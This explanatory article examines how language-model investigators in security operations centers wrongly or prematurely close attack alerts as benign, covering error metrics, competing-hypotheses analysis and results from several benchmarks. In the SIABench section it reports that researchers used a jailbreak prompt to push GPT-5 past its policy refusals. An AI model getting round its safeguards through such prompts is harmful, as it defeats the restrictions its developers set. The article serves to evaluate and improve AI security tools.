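# Measuring premature benign conclusions by language-model security investigators

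## What is a premature benign conclusion?

A premature benign conclusion is a decision to treat a security alert as harmless before the investigator has gathered enough evidence to justify it. Both human analysts and the language models that now investigate alerts make such decisions. Most alerts are harmless, so an investigator that closes nearly every alert as harmless will nearly always be right, but the ones it wrongly closes will be attacks.

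### From detection to closure

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. Its members do much of their work in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. This system collects logs from servers, firewalls and applications, puts them in a common format, stores them so they can be searched, and raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule.

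In an invented example, an account that normally runs backups logs in to a database server at 02:10 and copies a large volume of customer records to a storage address outside the company. This triggers a rule about large outbound transfers, which adds an alert to the queue.

Someone now has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or escalate it to an analyst for a deeper look. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual staffing. Junior "tier 1" analysts sort the incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates the ones they pass on, and tier 3 handles major incidents and proactively searches for threats.

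An alert alone rarely shows whether an attack has taken place. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOC analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the rest are what the paper calls benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that particular organisation. The backup alert could be one of these, and only the surrounding records can show whether it is.

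A model investigator is a language model that does this work with tools. It receives the alert, writes a search, reads the result, and either searches again or gives a verdict with a short justification. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, a model can pull up other alerts by rule, machine and time, find records that mention a given user or network address, count alerts over a period, and scan for spikes and rare combinations. No one gives the model the relevant evidence, so it has to choose what to look for and when to stop, and it can get either choice wrong.

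Suppose that in the backup case the model first searches for other alerts on the database server and finds none. It then searches for the server's name and finds a change ticket (a record of planned work) for maintenance on the server that night. It writes that the transfer matches scheduled maintenance and closes the alert. The empty first search probably contributed to that verdict, although an empty result shows only that the particular search found nothing.

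If the model had escalated a harmless alert, an analyst would have called the database team, heard about the maintenance and lost a few minutes. The process routinely corrects that kind of mistake, but it has no step for catching a wrong closure, and a closed alert may never be reviewed again. If an intruder did the copying, the SOC will find out only when something else goes wrong, and until then it has no reason to trust the model's closures any less. Wrong closures are not rare. Each of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts in their test.

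### Wrong, premature, or both

A wrongful closure occurs when an investigator closes an alert as benign although it belongs to a real attack. Suppose the investigator finds the ticket, confirms that the login came from the laptop of the engineer named on it, checks that the storage address belongs to an approved supplier, and closes the alert. Nobody knows that an intruder has taken over both the laptop and the supplier account. The verdict is wrong, but a careful human with the same records would probably have reached it too.

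A closure is premature if the investigator makes it before gathering enough evidence to justify it. Here the investigator finds the ticket and closes the investigation at once, without checking where the login came from or who owns the storage address. If an intruder did the copying, the closure is both premature and wrongful.

If the engineer had done the copying as planned, and the investigator had run the same searches and seen the same ticket, the verdict would be right but the closure would still be premature, because the investigator would have had no evidence to distinguish this case from the other one.

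That last case does no harm in a single instance, but it is dangerous as a habit because it is hard to notice in ordinary traffic. In a SOC that sees few attacks, an investigator that closes every alert for which it can find a ticket will build up a long record of correct verdicts, and that record will be a poor guide to how it handles a real attack. The definition also leaves open how much evidence is "enough". Tsegai and colleagues use one working standard in the agent they designed, which can close an alert only with positive evidence of harmless activity or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing. The first half of that standard needs care, because the ticket in the example is positive evidence of maintenance but doesn't show that this transfer was part of it.

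### A term from medicine

The term "premature closure" comes from research on diagnostic error. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) asked physicians, residents and medical students to draw up problem lists from three case abstracts, and found that premature closure was frequent. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) used a computer-based algorithm to audit patients' records. They assessed whether each diagnosis was justified, and "premature" has the same sense when applied to conclusions about alerts. In 24 of 35 cases, the diagnosis seemed unjustified in the way characteristic of premature closure. They also observed that other physicians accepted such conclusions easily and without question.

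Later definitions of premature closure emphasize either neglected alternatives or insufficient information. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), which analyzed 100 cases of error and found premature closure to be the most common cause, defines it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* and define it as committing to a conclusion before there is enough information. When they removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and allowed the models to abstain, the five models still picked a wrong answer about 70% of the time on average.

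Most proposed remedies rest on the hope that the two definitions describe one problem, so that an investigator who keeps a rival explanation in mind will also fetch the record that distinguishes it from the favoured one. Some experimental evidence supports this link in people. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading detail. When the detail came at the start, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent less time per word on the case. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that students who kept reading only to confirm a first guess could have produced the same pattern. They had also told the students to work fast and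 that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

Medical researchers disagree about the cause. Faulty knowledge was uncommon among the 100 cases from 2005, which suggests that the doctors knew enough but reasoned badly. Al Essa and colleagues think lack of knowledge matters a good deal, because in their earlier work misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. If they are right, telling an investigator to consider alternatives will achieve little unless it also has the knowledge to identify which records would distinguish between those alternatives.

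### Making explanations compete

An alternative-explanation method is any prompt, procedure or agent design that makes the investigator weigh rival explanations before reaching a verdict. It can be as simple as an instruction to list two other causes, or it can use three agents, where one proposes a verdict, another argues against it and a third decides.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a more formal version from intelligence work. It appears in Heuer's (1999) *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which is based on articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Dhami et al. (2019) describe it as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

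Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, then the evidence and arguments for and against each, including expected evidence that is missing. The analyst then makes a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and works across each row, noting whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Next, the analyst refines the wording of the hypotheses and removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between them. Only then does the analyst read down the columns, trying to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items that might be false, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and identifies future observations that would show events taking a different course than expected.

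For the backup alert, with three hypotheses and four pieces of evidence, the matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Attack | Authorised maintenance | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy ran at 02:10 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A change ticket books maintenance on the server that night | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The login came from an office laptop, not from the backup server | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
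| The storage address belongs to no approved supplier | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The hour fits all three explanations, since intruders and maintenance teams both work at night and a misconfigured backup job may well run then too. The ticket fits maintenance best, but an intrusion or a faulty job could also happen on a night when maintenance is booked. The laptop counts against misconfiguration, because a faulty automatic job would still have started from the backup server. The unknown address counts against maintenance, though a mistyped setting could explain it. Each innocent explanation now has one piece of evidence against it, and the attack has none. This does not prove an attack, but it means that the investigator who stopped after the second row had no grounds for closing the case.

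Heuer illustrates this with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to show which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one. Someone who starts with a favourite explanation can collect evidence like this and grow more certain, even though they would have seen the same evidence if a rival explanation were true.

The chapter also suggests a finer version, in which each cell holds a probability: if this hypothesis is true, how likely is this item? Bayes' rule then gives the effect of an item on two rivals:

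odds of attack against maintenance, after = odds before × P(item | attack) ÷ P(item | maintenance)

If a copy at 02:10 is equally likely under attack and maintenance, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If a ticket exists on 95% of nights with real maintenance and on 20% of nights with an attack, its ratio is about 0.21, so the ticket favours maintenance, which could not be seen from the plain "consistent" marks. If the unknown address has a probability of 0.9 under attack and 0.02 under maintenance, its ratio is 45. Provided the ticket and the address are independent under each hypothesis, together they multiply the odds of attack by about 9.5, raising them from 1 to 100 to roughly 1 to 11. Attack is still less likely than maintenance, but too likely for a sensible SOC to close the alert.

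The marks have a second weakness in this setting. "Attack" is such a loose hypothesis that it fits almost any record and collects few strikes, so an investigator that simply counted strikes would escalate far too often. The second step corrects this by having the analyst ask what evidence each hypothesis predicts. For example, "An intruder stole the backup account's password and copied the data out" predicts evidence that a search can fail to find, such as an earlier login from an unfamiliar place.

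A failed search can still leave a hypothesis open, however. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* distinguishes disproved hypotheses, which have positive evidence against them, from those that are merely unproven. Deception by an opponent is often only unproven, because a well-planned deception leaves little evidence, so an analyst should keep the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing. Intruders also hide their activity, so for the backup alert, it is worth asking who could have written the ticket.

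### When a person checks the verdict

A SOC could have a person review the alerts a model closes, but how much that would help depends on how a "safe" verdict affects the reviewer. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A group of 56 saw its verdict and a short rationale for every email. The remaining 59 got their emails in the agent's order but did not know that an agent was involved.

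The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some. He chose one malicious email for each analyst. If the analyst was in a group that saw verdicts, he labelled the email "not malicious" and added a plausible justification like those the agent gives for harmless mail. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. False "malicious" verdicts on harmless emails had no significant effect, so the analysts deferred mainly to verdicts that an email was safe.

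It was reasonable for the analysts to defer to the verdicts. They had learned beforehand that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which was true of their queues, and on harmless emails those who saw the verdicts were right more often than the control group (86% against 65%). The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain because each analyst saw only one falsely cleared email. The verdict may not explain all of it, since the control group saw its emails in random order while the others saw the supposedly malicious ones first. Judging an email is also a smaller task than investigating an intrusion.

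Microsoft's product already resolves the emails it judges harmless, so analysts spend no time on them. Bono takes the result as support for this practice, because review adds little if reviewers mostly agree with the agent. But reviewers who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and without review they would have caught none. Whether review is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent clears a malicious email.

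Practitioners also worry about this. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. Of the five risks they were asked about, the interviewees rated over-reliance highest, ahead of invented output and data leaks, mainly because it could let attacks through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A SOC manager described how this would happen. The model works well, somebody skips a review because that is easier, then skips it again, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over. Others doubted that written explanations would help, since a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. These are the perceptions of volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, who were often describing what they expected but had not yet seen.

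A larger survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked 536 professionals about their experience with AI. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than twenty times. These figures cover false alarms as well as false reassurance, so they do not measure how many attacks practitioners missed.

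Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred that a model err towards false alarms rather than missed attacks, and wanted humans to make the final check. False alarms had already been a problem for one of them, whose organisation had a model that kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because large encrypted transfers at night looked exactly like it. A model that escalated every alert would never dismiss a real attack as benign, but it would leave analysts with as many alerts to review as before.

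## How should wrongful closures be counted?

Counting only wrongful closures or only false alarms reveals little, because an investigator can always avoid the first by escalating more cases and the second by closing more.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a week, 50 of them from attacks. A model investigator closes 20 of those 50 and escalates 200 harmless alerts.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
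|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 30 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Benign alerts | 200 (false positives, FP) | 9,750 (true negatives, TN) | 9,950 |
| All alerts | 230 | 9,770 | 10,000 |

### The basic rates

The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that the investigator closes as benign:

false-negative rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on industrial intrusion detection, also lists it as the miss rate. The remaining 60% is the recall, or sensitivity. The matching figure for harmless alerts is the specificity, TN ÷ (TN + FP), which is 98.0% here.

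Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that really are benign, and investigation load is the share of all alerts that go to human analysts:

negative predictive value = TN ÷ (TN + FN) = 9,750 ÷ 9,770 = 99.8%

investigation load = (TP + FP) ÷ all alerts = 230 ÷ 10,000 = 2.3%

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.8%. A manager who saw only the accuracy, the negative predictive value and the load would probably be pleased, even though 40% of the SOC's attack alerts were wrongly closed. An investigator that closed every alert unread would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, and a load of zero.

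A SOC can use negative predictive value to judge how far to trust a closed alert. But when attacks are rare, even closing alerts at random gives a value close to 100%, about 99.5% in this queue. The model's 99.8% means that about one in 490 closed alerts is an attack, compared with one in 200 incoming alerts. This is a modest improvement, but the percentages make it hard to see.

Negative predictive value also depends on the share of alerts that come from attacks. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues used, 225 of 1,247 alerts (18%) came from an attack. An investigator with the same 40% false-negative rate and 98% specificity would have a negative predictive value of about 92% on that set. A value measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the value in a live SOC.

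Load should not fall below the share of alerts that are attacks, because every attack alert ought to reach an analyst. If 18% of alerts are attacks, an investigator with a load below 18% must have closed some of them. In that test, the design with the lowest load (8.5%) took a majority vote over three separate investigations and dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues therefore advise reading load together with the false-negative rate.

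### Combining both errors in one score

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) ÷ 2 = (60% + 98.0%) ÷ 2 = 79.0%

Closing everything scores 50%, and so does escalating everything, which removes the absurd result that accuracy gave.

The F score combines recall with precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attacks. Precision in the example is 30 ÷ 230, or 13.0%. The weighted form has a parameter β that sets how much recall matters:

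F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Written in counts, this is the same as:

F = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

With β = 1, recall and precision have equal weight and the investigator scores 0.21. With β = 3 it scores 0.44.

The formula leaves out correctly closed benign alerts (TN). *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains that this can be useful in document search, where a huge number of correctly ignored documents should not inflate the score. The same applies to triage, where thousands of easy closures should not make up for missed attacks. *Evaluation* (2020), however, criticises recall, precision and the F score for ignoring how well a system handles negative examples, and for carrying over the mix of positive and negative examples in the test set.

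The F score's dependence on the proportion of attacks is the more serious problem here. If the same investigator moved from the invented queue to one where 18% of alerts are attacks, its F score with β = 1 would rise from 0.21 to 0.71, although it would be no better at investigating. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain an inflated share of attacks. It also recommends discussing false positives relative to the number of benign events, so that readers can judge the workload.

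Test designers have good reason to inflate that share, since a realistic queue of 10,000 alerts may contain only 50 attacks to learn from. They can still report the false-negative rate and the specificity, which don't depend on that share. A SOC can then use these rates to work out the precision, load and negative predictive value for its own queue. This assumes the attacks and harmless alerts in the test are about as hard to judge as the SOC's own.

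### Alerts or attacks?

An attack often raises several alerts. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password from an unknown device and then copies a database may trigger three rules. If the investigator wrongly closes two of the alerts, an analyst can still find the attack through the third.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts wrongful closures by alert and by attack. An attack alert is "closed" if the model dismisses it. An attack is "lost" if earlier stages had detected it and no alert on it remains. The test used a simulated environment modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The scored period lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks, and the detection software raised at least one alert on 39 of them. Two Google models then triaged the alerts. In 59 of these alerts, the models could see at least one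 event from a scored attack.

| Model | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost | Attacks still visible to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 of 59 (53%) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 (36%) | 12 of 39 (31%) | 27 of 73 (37%) |

Analysts still caught a few attacks after a wrongful closure because those attacks had raised other alerts. The last column has a larger denominator because it includes 34 attacks that never raised an alert. Triage measures cannot include these attacks, so an investigator could have a false-negative rate of zero and analysts would still be unaware of almost half the attacks.

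With only 39 attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the share lost runs from about 29% to 59% for flash-lite and from 19% to 46% for Gemini 4, so the test is too small to show which model loses fewer. Counting alerts instead gives a larger sample of 59, but they may not be independent, because several can come from one attack and a model that misreads one may well misread the others. The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would expect.

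The two counts can differ much more than this. Canale also tested a complete pipeline in which a fixed policy limited what the model could close. Over three simulated runs of this pipeline, Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alerts without losing an attack. The detection software had spread the evidence of each attack across the linked accounts and machines, so every attack with a closed alert also had one that wasn't closed. In three further runs, the same pipeline lost four attacks.

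The model in that pipeline made 109 serious mistakes when counted by alert but none in the first three runs when counted by attack, in large part because the software supplied spare alerts. A SOC deciding whether to deploy a whole system should therefore count attacks. A researcher testing whether a new prompt makes a model less prone to wrongful closure should count alerts, because the model decides each one separately.

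Counting attacks is also lenient, because an attack counts as visible if one alert survives, even if that alert arrives hours after the others or contains the least informative part of the evidence.

Counting alerts has the opposite weakness, because it gives most weight to the activity that triggers the most alerts. All 225 attack alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues came from one multi-stage attack scenario. Of these, 126 came from a search for hidden web directories and 94 from a scan for WordPress vulnerabilities, while only two came from the intruder gaining higher privileges. Closing both would add less than one percentage point to an investigator's false-negative rate, although they may be the alerts an analyst would most want to see. Counting whole attacks would not help either, because every design escalated at least 32 of the alerts, so none missed the attack completely.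 For a test like this, a separate false-negative rate for each stage of the attack is more informative, if each stage has enough alerts.

The choice of unit also affects load. Canale groups all alerts on one account or machine within 24 hours into a "dossier", because that is what an analyst opens. An analyst may be able to review ten false alarms about one server together, but may need four separate reviews for one attack that touches four accounts.

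### What to do with "uncertain"

Many investigators can decline to say whether an alert is malicious or benign. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, let four models answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". The models judged a vague alert about a web server, 100 times with logs from a period of attack and 100 times with logs from a quiet period. In one condition the models saw only the alert and a summary of the logs, and in the other they worked through a sequence of searches first. The researchers counted "uncertain" answers as wrong when calculating accuracy, but not as false negatives.

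With only the summary, all four models had an accuracy of 0% on the attack logs. The paper's table of verdicts shows that Gemma 3 called the attack benign in all 100 runs, while GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 and never closed the alert. The paper's text attributes the 0% to the models calling the attack benign, which doesn't match the table's results for GPT-5-mini. The two models have the same accuracy even though a SOC using Gemma would have missed this attack every time and one using GPT-5-mini would have had a person look at it every time.

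Eilertsen and colleagues argue that an uncertain verdict is better than closing an attack, even though it creates manual work. That is a good reason to count "uncertain" as safe, as long as the manual work is counted too. After the searches, GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 attack runs but answered "uncertain" in all 100 quiet runs. It closed no cases, so it made no wrongful closures, but a SOC that sent its uncertain cases to analysts would have an analyst workload of 100%.

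The case against is that an "uncertain" verdict is safe only if someone follows up on the alert in time. If uncertain alerts go to a low-priority list that nobody reaches before the records expire, the SOC has in effect closed them. A model can also answer "uncertain" without having searched for anything.

HESP is a controller that chooses searches for small models running on an organisation's own hardware, and can also decide when to stop. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) use a stricter main measure, the share of investigations that end with the right cause, backed by a record that only this cause would produce. Abstaining and running out of budget both count as failures. For missed attacks, however, they count only investigations that reached a verdict.

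That restriction can leave few cases to count. When the model Qwen2.5-7B chose its own searches, it reached a verdict in only six or seven of 72 investigations. A missed-attack rate based on so few cases could be low by luck, or because the model gave verdicts only on easy ones. Liu and Wang therefore also report the share of investigations without a verified verdict, which was 88% to 97% for the 7B model when it worked without the controller's help. Comparing two methods requires both figures, because a method can lower the missed-attack rate by causing the model to give no verdict on hard cases.

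A simple solution is to calculate the false-negative rate twice, once counting uncertain attack alerts as escalated and once counting them as closed. After its searches, Gemma 3 labeled the attack malicious in 81 runs, benign in 4 and uncertain in 15, so its rate is 4% if analysts review the uncertain cases and 19% if nobody does. Both figures come from repeated runs on a single attack and may not hold for others.

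### How much worse is a missed attack?

Most of the SOC staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed would rather have false alarms than missed attacks, but scoring requires deciding how many false alarms one missed attack is worth. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) chose an F score with β = 3 for *SIR-Bench*, their benchmark for cloud incident investigation. They describe this as weighting recall nine times more heavily than precision, because β is squared in the formula.

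They give two reasons. First, a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Second, the errors tend to have different causes: a model that escalates a harmless alert is usually being cautious, while one that dismisses a real attack has more likely invented facts or reasoned shallowly. The first reason is sound. The second is weaker, because a model can escalate an alert without investigating just as easily as it can close one. Neither reason explains why the weight should be nine rather than three or fifty.

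Begimher and colleagues also replace the standard score's precision term with specificity, the share of benign cases that the agent correctly rejects. Their score therefore doesn't change with the proportion of attacks. Their agent detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of benign cases, for a reported score of 0.942. At those rates, the agent would make about 2,650 false escalations in the invented queue of 10,000 alerts. Its *SIR-Bench* score would stay at 0.94, while its standard F score with β = 3 would be about 0.15.

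The printed formula appears to swap two terms, so anyone reusing it should check it first. It multiplies the detection rate by β² in the denominator, which gives the extra weight to rejecting benign cases. With the agent's two rates, the printed formula gives 0.75. Multiplying the other rate by β² instead gives 0.94, which is consistent with the reported result. The paper's estimate of about 0.86 for human analysts also fits only this second version.

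Every combined score gives missed attacks some weight relative to escalated harmless alerts, whether or not its users chose that weight. Suppose a more cautious investigator handles the invented queue. It closes 10 attack alerts instead of the original investigator's 20, but escalates 1,000 harmless alerts instead of 200.

| Investigator | Attack alerts closed | Benign alerts escalated | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F score, β = 3 |
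|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 200 | 97.8% | 79.0% | 0.44 |
| More cautious | 10 | 1,000 | 89.9% | 85.0% | 0.27 |
| Closes everything | 50 | 0 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 0 | 9,950 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 0.05 |

The cautious investigator has the higher balanced accuracy, and the original has the higher F score. The cautious one catches 10 more attack alerts but makes 800 more false escalations, or 80 for each extra attack alert caught. In balanced accuracy, one missed attack alert counts as much as 199 false escalations, only because the queue has 199 times as many benign alerts as attack alerts, so the trade raises the score. In the F score, catching one more attack alert helps the original investigator about as much as removing 21 false escalations, so the same trade lowers the score.

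A SOC can avoid this by naming its own price. If closing an attack alert costs k times as much as escalating a harmless one, then:

total cost = k × FN + FP

The cautious investigator is the better choice if k is above 80. The value of k also determines when closing an alert makes sense. If p is the probability that the alert belongs to an attack, the expected loss is k × p from closing it and 1 − p from escalating it, so closing is better only when p is below 1 ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 10% for k = 9 and about 1.2% for k = 80.

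A reasonable-looking scoring rule can imply a much looser threshold for closing alerts. In one experiment, Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for a correct verdict and a penalty of 1 point for closing an attack. Sending an attack to review earned half a point, and sending a harmless alert to review earned nothing. If the chance of an attack is p, closing an alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The backup alert from the first section has odds of attack against maintenance of about 1 to 11, or a chance of attack of about 8%, so this rule favors closing it. The rule would still favor closing it if the penalty were five times larger, because the threshold would fall only to about 15%. Under the simpler cost formula, a SOC would escalate that alert only if it considered one missed attack worse than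 about 11 false escalations.

Applying such a threshold to individual alerts requires a reliable probability, and a model's stated confidence may not be reliable. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a forecaster who answers 50% every time, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The total cost formula avoids this problem because it needs only a count of each kind of error and a price for each.

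## What do current security benchmarks measure, and what do they find?

Miss rates in published tests of model investigators range from zero to 70%. Most of these figures can't be compared directly because the tests involve very different tasks. In some, the model has to search for evidence, while in others it receives a file that already contains the attack. A few tests don't require a verdict.

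### When the agent has to search

Tsegai and colleagues designed ALERT-BENCH to reproduce everyday triage. They take the logs from a public recording of a staged attack on an enterprise network and replay them in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's rules raise alerts on both the attack and the ordinary activity around it. The agent starts with one of these alerts and no other information. It must search the replayed logs and then either escalate or dismiss the alert, with no option to answer "uncertain".

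The recording comes with notes on which events belonged to the attack. Alerts that match one of these events count as attack alerts, and all others count as benign. The researchers chose the recording with the fewest alerts out of eight so that they could run several agents on it. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

They ran five agent designs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest design makes at most three tool calls before it answers, and it closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The worst design writes questions to check its own verdict, then revises the verdict. It closed 158 alerts (70.2%) and processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest design.

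All five designs tended not to escalate alerts. Their published scores imply that the simplest design wrongly escalated about one of the 1,022 benign alerts, and the worst about 69. The evidence for most of the missed attacks seems to have been available, because 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one design, and all five designs had the same model and tools. Few attack alerts looked exactly like harmless ones, since only three had a log line that also appeared in benign activity, ignoring the time and process number.

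SIR-Bench also makes the agent search, but its makers at Amazon Web Services stage the attacks themselves. Begimher and colleagues took 129 incident patterns from the company's own response records, after removing anything that could identify a customer. For each pattern, a program called Once Upon A Threat goes through the following steps:

1. It builds a cloud environment like the one in the original incident, with servers, storage and user roles that have realistic permissions.
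2. It carries out the attack from a machine in a separate account, keeping the original order of events but compressing the time between them. It might use a leaked access key to take on roles in other accounts, list the stored files, and copy them out.
3. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions taken in an account, records all this as it would record a real attack.
4. The program matches each step it took to the resulting log records, which gives a list of what a good investigator should find.

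Security engineers then correct the list. They add conclusions that require inference, such as recognising that a new user with a new access key gives the attacker a way back in, and remove findings that the logs can't support. A language model creates variations of the cases by changing names, regions and techniques, and the engineers reject about 15% of these as unrealistic or lacking enough evidence. The finished set of 794 cases contains 475 attacks and 319 harmless activities that resemble attacks, such as legitimate administration, intentionally public storage, or access by a business partner.

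Begimher and colleagues report results for only one agent, Amazon's own, running on a model they don't name. It missed an average of 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) over ten runs. The researchers estimate that experienced human analysts miss 10–15%, but that figure comes from operational records, not these cases. Since Amazon built both the test and the only agent tested on it, nobody can yet tell how much of the low miss rate comes from the agent and how much from the cases.

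Some of the published totals are also inconsistent. The results by attack type imply that the agent rejected about 69% of the harmless cases, but the overall figure is 73.4%. The missed-attack count matches the results by type, so the discrepancy affects the false-alarm count but not the headline result.

In the Oslo study, Eilertsen and colleagues give the agent much more direction. The alert is invented and reads only "Suspicious behaviour", and it comes with a summary of the network detection logs. The model can choose up to four ready-made queries and write one of its own, and it must also run a keyword search over the text logs. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third either gives the verdict or requests one more round of searches. The correct verdicts come from the timeline of a public dataset. Each set of logs covers half an hour, whether or not it contains an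 attack.

Averaged over four small models, detection rose from 0% with the summary alone to 93% with the searches. Because the 0% counts "uncertain" as a failure, the better comparison is the share of attack runs that the models closed as benign, which fell from 34% to 1.75%.

The clearest sign of the attack, 286 failed logins for one user, was not in the summary of network detections. But the search instructions listed repeated login failures as the first behaviour to look for and suggested "failure" as a keyword. The study therefore shows that these models can recognise password guessing when told to look for it, but not that they would search for it without that instruction.

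### When the evidence comes with the alert

Two other benchmarks remove most of the search. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 triage alerts. Each alert comes with a packet capture, which is a recording of network traffic, containing about 10,000 packets. The model works in a Linux environment with standard analysis tools and must decide whether the alert is a true or a false positive. It chooses how to examine the capture, but it doesn't have to work out where in the company's records to look for evidence.

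The captures come from two public datasets that label each network connection as malicious or benign. Jajodia and colleagues ran two common intrusion detection programs on the traffic to generate alerts, then matched the alerts to the labels. They tested four models.

| Model | Attack alerts called false (of 55) | Benign alerts called real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 (2%) | 7 (9%) |
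| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 (15%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 (43%) |

GPT-5 and Claude did well on both kinds of alert, so their low miss rates did not come from escalating everything. However, the sample has only 55 attacks, and 50 of them come from one dataset. Each of the four models missed exactly one of the five attacks from the other dataset. GPT-5 also returned policy errors on some of the work, and the researchers used a jailbreak prompt (text meant to bypass a model's restrictions) to get it through every scenario. A real SOC would have to decide what to do with alerts that its model refuses to investigate.

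The same models did worse when they had to reconstruct a whole incident. In the other part of SIABench, they answer 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as which file an employee downloaded or how the attacker avoided detection. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of about 82% of the questions per incident, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 scenarios made of operating-system logs, which record actions such as a program opening a file or connecting to another machine. The test program splits the logs into pieces, gives the model one piece at a time, and combines the answers, so the model does no searching.

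The researchers created 25 scenarios by running known attack techniques and ordinary tasks on virtual machines and recording when each one ran. They took the other 26 from a large dataset published by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The times in DARPA's account of the attacks were often a few seconds off, so the researchers located the attack records by hand. Five of the benign scenarios use false alarms that a research detector raised, which makes them a fairer test of triage than arbitrary quiet periods.

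One of the four tasks is triage, with 10 attack scenarios and 15 benign ones. On a compact version of the logs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick missed no attacks, and GPT-5 mini missed three. All three were attacks on Linux machines, whose original logs were also short enough to use. On the original logs, GPT-5 mini caught all three, but GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick each missed one attack they had caught before. Both versions contained the same evidence, so the format alone changed some verdicts.

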